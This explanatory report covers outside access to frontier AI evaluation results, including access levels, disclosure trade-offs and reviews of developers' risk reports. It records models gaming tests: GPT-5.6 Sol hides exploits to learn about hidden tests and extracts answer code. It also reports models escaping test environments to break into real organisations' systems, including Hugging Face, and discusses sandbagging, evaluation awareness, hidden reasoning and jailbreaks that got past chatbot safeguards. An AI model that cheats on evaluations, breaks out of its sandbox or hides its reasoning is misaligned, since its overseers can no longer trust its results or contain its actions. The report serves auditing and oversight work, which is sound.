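# Access to Frontier AI Evaluation Results for Independent Auditors and Smaller States

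## What an evaluation result is and who holds it

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its developer, the company that trains it, holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that all its behaviour depends on) and the internal records of its tests. Developers and a few outsiders run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards prevent. Governments, auditors, insurers and customers make decisions that depend on the results, but most of them see only what a developer or a testing body chooses to publish. This makes it harder to check what developers claim and to enforce rules on them.

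### One test, from prompt to release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI systems. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a route through it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

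Each run began with an objective and no hints. The model started on a separate machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to recover the password hash of an administrator account in the company's research domain. An intruder can reuse such a hash, which is a scrambled form of the password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models then worked alone for hours, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. The log of this work is the raw record of the test, and the score contains much less information. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* explains that a run counted as a success if the model supplied the correct hash.

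GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Those numbers are misleading without the test conditions. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but no security team watched it. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they began from what the researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, called "a position of assumed compromise". A reader who saw only "12 out of 12" would picture a break-in from outside. In this report, an evaluation result therefore means the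 outcome of a test together with the conditions needed to interpret it, such as the model version, tools, number of attempts and safeguards.

AISI interpreted the result to mean that both Astra models can autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened network with no known attack path. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, added that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

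The release decision belonged to OpenAI. AISI tested a pre-release version on 10–13 November, and on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's main finding that the model meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own risk framework and that the company applied its strongest safeguards so far. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model can reach that threshold when it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities and develop exploits against hardened real-world systems. The public learned of AISI's findings two weeks after the release.

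### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

That release went ahead despite a dangerous capability. An earlier decision was based on a different kind of evidence. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, among other shortcomings, it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope.

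A capability test, such as Zero Energy, measures what a model can do. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model (trained refusals, filters, monitoring, account suspensions) withstand someone trying to get past them.

OpenAI ran both a capability test and a propensity test on GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives the figures. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a capability test in which it must build a working attack on a known flaw in a remote system. In the companion propensity test, it left an out-of-scope service alone 99.93% of the time, and 100% when given deployment safety instructions. A 99.93% rate still means about seven violations in every ten thousand tests.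 How much that matters depends on how often the model encounters such situations in real use, which outsiders have little means of knowing.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits on behalf of Congress, tested the safeguards of four AI platforms in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly tried to get help with planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that all four showed some resistance, but the investigators got past it on each in under 12 hours. GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

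Every capability score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes a blog post in which AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, larger budgets or a human steering the model could all have improved them. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have made too little effort, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. Propensity tests have a related weakness, because good conduct by a model that recognises a test is weaker evidence about its conduct elsewhere. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

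### Access to models, records and conclusions

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as any customer can. The GAO investigators worked this way, without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester inspect the model's internals, including its weights and computations.

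These labels leave out which version of the model the tester receives, which can matter just as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside evaluators early checkpoints (snapshots of a model before release) and versions with fewer safeguards. Several evaluators also received the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

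Testers with access to a model can run new experiments, and readers with access to records (prompts, logs, settings, individual scores) can check experiments that someone else ran. Anyone who receives only conclusions, such as "this model meets the Critical threshold", has to trust whoever drew them.

Auditors can learn things from evaluation records that they could not learn by testing the model themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs had found three cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, The Indian Express reported. An outsider with unlimited access to the same models could not have established that this had happened. Records are also more practical when a test is too expensive to repeat. Before releasing its gpt-oss models,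 OpenAI retrained them adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure to do this, so OpenAI gave assessors its test outputs and details of its methods, and changed the procedure in response to their comments.

### Who holds what

The table shows the usual position of each party. The host state is the state where a developer is based and whose government can influence or compel the developer directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a host-state testing institute.

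| Holder | The model | Records of tests | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including weights and unreleased versions | All internal records | All of them; decides what to publish |
| Host-state agencies | Pre-release access, sometimes before other governments | Their own, plus what the developer shares | Their own, plus the developer's reports to them |
| Partner states' testing institutes | Pre-release access under voluntary agreements, sometimes with safeguards off | Their own, plus what the developer shares | Their own, some of which they publish |
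| Contracted evaluators | Early or less restricted versions, under confidentiality terms | Their own, plus selected developer results | Their own; the developer may have to approve publication |
| Regulators | Depends on their legal powers | What the law allows them to demand | Developers' filings and public documents |
| Other states | The released product, where it is available | Usually none | Public documents and whatever partners pass on |
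| The public | The released product, with safeguards on | Very few | System cards and published test reports |

An auditor is an evaluator who is independent of the developer and checks its claims or conduct against a stated standard, using non-public information where needed. Auditors have no row of their own because their position depends on who gives them access. An auditor may work as a contractor, on a regulator's behalf, or as an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer for a period with access close to an employee's.

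Few of these positions are secure. The UK institute's access rests on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Contracted evaluators can publish useful detail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 security challenges, against 34 for its predecessor. But the sample contract terms OpenAI has released require the company's written approval before an evaluator publishes.

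### Three gaps in what outsiders know

In economics, information asymmetry means that one party to a transaction knows more than another party who must rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem from the limits of scientific understanding, since policymakers would still lack information that developers hold even if researchers fully understood AI systems. People outside the developer face three information gaps, and closing one leaves the others open.

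Outsiders may not know what a model can do. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented the model's cyber abilities as a serious danger, and sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to settle the matter by compiling all the public evidence it could find. Outsiders know even less when a developer uses a system only internally, because they have no product to examine. Even well-informed testers can misjudge a model's abilities. AISI, for example, had expected that no public model would complete Zero Energy in 2026.

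According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. What developers promise to share with governments can leave out the same information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for sharing evaluation results because the company decides what to tell governments and has not committed to publishing its evaluation reports.

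A reader may have the evidence and still be unable to judge it. A ministry that obtained the complete Zero Energy logs would need staff who could follow protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. GAO had to consult outside experts to find out whether the explosive in the chatbots' plans would detonate. Further disclosure does little for such readers, who need expertise or an intermediary who has it. Brundage and colleagues cite this need in arguing for auditors, who would examine confidential material and publish conclusions that others could rely on.

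All three gaps weaken verification, the use of evidence to establish whether a party has kept a commitment. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model above a certain capability threshold. A regulator who does not know how capable the model is cannot tell whether the promise applies. If the developer reports a score below the threshold, the regulator needs the test conditions and people who can interpret them to rule out weak elicitation.

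### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

Developers and governments have good reasons to withhold parts of a result. The most obvious is to prevent misuse. GAO left the prompts and bypass methods out of its report for safety reasons, and developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons. Another reason is to protect trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate grounds for limiting what companies reveal about training data. A third is to protect customers' privacy when test records draw on real conversations, since the people in them did not agree to publication.

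National security can be a reason to withhold both findings, which may show an adversary what defences a model can defeat, and a government's own testing methods. Governments can be as reluctant as companies to release information. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give a nonprofit key documents on the administration's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Testers also have to protect their questions. AISI plans further tests on other companies' models, and a published solution to Zero Energy could enter those models' training data. A success might then reflect memory more than skill.

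Most of these reasons justify withholding only part of a result. The danger of publishing a working attack prompt does not justify withholding the model version, the number of attempts or whether safeguards were on. Trade secrecy is the hardest claim for an outsider to assess, because checking it requires seeing the withheld information.

The case for disclosure starts with a conflict of interest, because a developer judges whether its product is safe enough to release while competing to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outside testers from the UK and US governments have also found problems that developers fixed before release. Published findings reach people who will never have access to the model. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out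 of date.

The usual compromise is redaction, which means removing information from a report before it reaches a wider audience. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and redacted versions to everyone else. A disclosure arrangement is a set of such rules about who receives which evaluation information, when, and what they may do with it.

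### States that cannot inspect the systems they face

In this report, a smaller state is one, rich or poor, that hosts no frontier developer and has no assured access to unreleased systems. It still faces the risks, because attackers abroad can use AI to target the networks of its hospitals, banks and ministries. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have all recently faced AI-assisted cyberattacks. Haigh expects capabilities like those in the Zero Energy test to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download, during 2027. Smaller states also depend on supply decisions made elsewhere. In June 2026, temporary US export restrictions effectively barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

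Such a state can test a model once it is on sale, but only with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to attack a replica of the national grid's control network, the testers learn something about its refusals but very little about what it could do for an attacker who got around the safeguards. To measure that, they would need a version without safeguards, which they have no assured way to obtain.

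## Reading what developers publish

Someone with no access to a model has to start with documents. Developers publish system cards, and some also publish risk reports, where they argue more broadly about how dangerous their models are. Outside testers publish summaries of their work. These documents differ a great deal in what they leave out, so it helps to ask the same questions about every result.

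### A procedure for one published result

The reader should first write down the claim that the result is meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about capabilities, claims about safeguards, and comparisons between models under equal conditions. A test designed for one kind of claim can be poor evidence for another. For example, running every model in the same harness (the software that supplies a model's tools, prompts and memory) makes a comparison fair but may understate what each model can do.

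The reader then looks for answers to eight questions, and writes "not stated" wherever the document has none.

1. Which version of the model did the testers use? One product name can cover several versions with different abilities. A risk report may also apply only to models that existed on a certain date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has separate sections on coverage dates and unreleased models, which are worth checking before applying its conclusions to a newer product.
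2. Which safeguards were on? A refusal can look like inability. If the safeguards were themselves the subject of the test, the strength of the attack matters. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts built a custom attack harness and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that gets past the safeguards across many requests. Simple prompting might have missed it.
3. What tools and computing budget did the model have? AISI raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget, so the score was only a lower bound.
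4. How many attempts did the model get, and how did the testers combine them? "Solved at least once in ten attempts" and "solved in an average attempt" can describe very different abilities.
5. What is the human baseline? Sometimes people with known skills did the same task against the clock. Sometimes the testers only estimated how long it would take.
6. What was the scoring rule? The important details are who or what graded the runs, whether anyone read the logs, and how the testers treated runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test.
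7. Who ran the test, and on what terms? The answer should cover who paid, what access the testers had and who could block publication.
8. What is missing? Marked redactions are easy to find. Unmarked omissions are harder, but comparing a system card with the developer's previous one may reveal a test that has disappeared.

Missing details often suggest whether a score might be too low or too high. If a report gives no budget or describes little effort at elicitation, the model may be more capable than its score implies. If the testers did not check for cheating, or for test answers in the training data, the model may be less capable.

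Even a test result that shows no problem can need further scrutiny. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that Apollo found clear signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition.

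### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of task AI models can complete. It gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It records how consistently the model finishes each task and fits a curve that relates success to human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out, and a model may finish a "ten-hour" task much faster than a person would.

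In June 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

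The time horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model gets credit for work it did not do |

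METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The choice of rule changes the estimate more than twentyfold, and none of the estimates shows how long a task the model could have completed without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs leaves so little data on long tasks that the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different test setup might have produced different figures.

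The problem had come up earlier with GPT-5.4, when METR's first estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting the tests. Anyone quoting a time horizon should also give the scoring rule, which for GPT-5.6 Sol means quoting all three estimates.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning. Applying the eight questions reveals other gaps. METR identified the versions it tested, the final one and a "railfree" one, but in its summary it ranked the cheating rate without giving a figure. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat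 the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What ten runs can show

Before Zero Energy, AISI used an easier simulated network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in AISI's first tests of the model, and averaged 22 steps. A month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 runs, according to an AISI post quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

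A headline could say that the success rate had doubled. But ten runs are a small sample, and an exact confidence interval shows how little they pin down. Suppose that each run is independent and has the same true chance of success, p. The lower end of the 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 is the value of p at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

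- Lower end: P(3 or more successes) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.07.
- Upper end: P(3 or fewer successes) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.65.

The interval for the earlier version is therefore about 7% to 65%. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives about 26% to 88%.

These runs do not establish that the newer version is better at this test. Overlapping intervals cannot show whether the two versions differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. Other evidence does point to an improvement. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, and The Decoder reports that no earlier model had completed it,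 including the previous Mythos version.

The intervals account only for chance and do not cover other networks, larger budgets or a security team that fights back. Quinn reported in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not determine after the first tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's success rate, p, is the value at which ten straight failures would occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

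A low success rate still matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. At 7%, the bottom of the interval for the earlier Mythos version, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about half the time. OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

### Reporting standards and transparency scores

Several groups have tried to standardise what evaluation reports contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. To meet the standard, a developer must explain how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model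 and any human comparison group performed, and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. STREAM includes a three-page template. Outsiders can also use the standard as a checklist, although a developer could meet every requirement and still describe a weak test.

Audit cards cover the circumstances of an evaluation. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators report who they are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports the researchers studied left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the evaluators' type of access. STREAM helps mostly with the first six of the eight questions above, and audit cards with the last two.

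OpenAI's playbook asks for much of the same information: the claim, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for validity. It makes these details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". That exception is reasonable in principle, but developers decide how far it extends in their own reports.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose overall. The December 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

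The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies. Many of the index's points are for subjects other than dangerous capabilities, such as training data, so IBM's high score does not mean that IBM publishes the best evidence about frontier risks. The scores also predate the models released in 2026. They are more useful for finding what a company withholds than for judging whether its models are safe.

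### When outsiders review a developer's risk report

A company can disclose a lot and still make a weak argument. One way to check the argument is to show an outside reviewer the evidence behind it. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions.

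In one answer, Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, which makes monitoring less trustworthy. When METR asked for details, which a reader of the public version would have had no reason to do, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

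METR judges a report's main claims on whether the developer presents its evidence adequately, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate.

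Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review to reflect the changes, but it recommends the original, which covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026).

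METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, namely its own capability tests and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. Public use cannot provide the same reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally.

Private evidence can also settle an objection for reasons readers cannot see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety-research tasks than earlier models, and METR objected that this was little evidence without further analysis of the cause. Anthropic then privately shared some information about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection without telling readers what it had learned. Private correspondence also revealed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out harmful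 side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic thought the model's true performance was probably lower than reported, but the discovery made METR somewhat more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

METR can also comment on redactions that the public cannot assess. It found the five in the March report broadly justified, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

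In these reviews, METR assessed an argument but did not repeat most of the tests behind it. In 2025 it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training, and it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems with its own data, but decided that the data did not match the behaviour those systems were meant to detect. In the May review, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. It also did not investigate in depth whether automated AI research would give early warning of danger in biology or cybersecurity, because it lacked the expertise.

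The depth of a review can vary even within a single risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the company's internal version and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

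METR had far more access when it reviewed the automated-research section of the same report, spending about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The company had said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

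METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. Readers know from METR that important evidence is missing, but they have to rely largely on its judgement for the 80% figure.

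## Working out how much access a test needs

METR could correct Anthropic's reports because it saw evidence that other readers did not. Any auditor who wants to run new tests or check old ones has to ask a developer for similar access. A general request for "deep access" is easy to refuse and leaves both sides unsure what would satisfy it. Auditors do better to start from the question they want to answer, work out what evidence could answer it, and ask for the access needed to get it.

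OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, signed in November 2026, roughly follows this order. Six Apollo staff are to spend four months inside the company assessing four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Only the claim about strong tests can be checked mainly by experimenting on a model. Apollo needs training data and records of what OpenAI changed during training to check the claim about training. It needs monitoring records to check the claim about internal use, because a new experiment cannot show what a model did in the past. OpenAI has agreed to provide selected material of each kind, along with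 researchers who can explain it.

### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs will miss important failures. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.

The calculation that gave an upper bound for a score of 0 out of 10 also gives the number of tests needed to rule out a rare failure. To rule out with 95% confidence that a model fails on a small fraction p of the prompts users send, an auditor needs about 3/p tests on such prompts without a failure. For a failure that occurs once in a million prompts, that is about three million tests. An auditor who ran that many would still learn little about attackers, who search for prompts that make the model fail.

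White-box access makes the search more efficient. Auditors can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to find inputs that make the model fail. This is harder with text than with images, because words do not change by small amounts. Even so, researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to build attacks on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Auditors can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back.

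White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Prompting can turn up examples of this but cannot show that none exist. The auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not do this if they found that no classifier can predict from the model's internal state whether the user is liberal or conservative.

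Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. An auditor can have complete access to a model's weights and still lack all of these.

*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a sharp reply to this argument from a professional black-box auditor, contends that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave the reasons to engineers. An auditor who is also paid to fix problems has an incentive to find fixable ones. mathbabe's audits use historical data on how a system treated real people, so they don't depend on guessing the right inputs. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, mathbabe doesn't mind what its internal reasoning looks like.

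The two sides have different systems in mind. A hospital's scoring algorithm may have years of decisions to examine, while an unreleased frontier model has none, and its auditors want to find some kinds of failure before they happen in real use. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a middle position. They treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the specific system with fewer risks than deeper access, and leave open when an auditor needs more.

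### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time available. It combines the three into access levels and relates these to the EU Code of Practice's requirement for "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
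|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs before release, checkpoints, a version without safety training, the chain of thought, and the option to turn filters off | System prompt, available tools, dangerous topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus detailed methods of internal tests, running settings and non-public tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
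| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

AL1 counts as black-box access but gives evaluators much more than customers get. With refusals and filters off, evaluators can estimate what the model can do, and the chain of thought helps them tell a refusal from a failure. They are still likely to find only the more obvious problems. AL1 reveals little about the model's design, although a malicious evaluator could use the version without safety training to prepare a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for minor updates and low-risk models.

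AL2 makes measurements more precise. Suppose a model chooses a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in a thousand attempts. A tester who sees only outputs would need thousands of attempts to estimate that rate. With log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words, the tester can calculate it from a single query. Fine-tuning also gives a better estimate of the model's maximum capability. But evaluators may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities. If leaked, their fine-tuning data and any weaknesses they find in the filters would also help attackers. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for large jumps in capability and believe that frontier companies could already provide it safely.

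At AL3, evaluators can look for abilities and intentions that never appear in outputs. The main evidence comes from activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce an answer. Evaluators can also check the developer's own results against complete transcripts. AL3 carries the greatest risks. Activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, competitors could copy methods for selecting training data, and test transcripts may contain hazardous details. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing, because OpenAI's November agreements include one with Goodfire, a laboratory that will analyse model internals. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that nobody has defined the "deep access"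 that Goodfire says it will have.

Time limits what evaluators can do with the rest of their access. With one to three weeks, they mostly have to reuse existing tests, because designing new ones, fixing faults and repeating failed runs takes longer. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the developer may change the model while the evaluators are still working on an older version.

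The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had too many records to review themselves in the time available. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which one of the researchers said often left out key details or got things wrong.

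The colour labels are a poor basis for a request because researchers use them differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. An auditor who asks for "grey-box access" may therefore not get what the test needs, and can avoid this by naming the method, such as fine-tuning, instead.

Charnock and colleagues say that one aspect of access does not appear to substitute for another. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outputs, even for an evaluator with the full training data. They accept partial trade-offs, however. For example, a company that cannot offer much time could provide log-probabilities so that evaluators need fewer runs.

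### Measuring what more access buys

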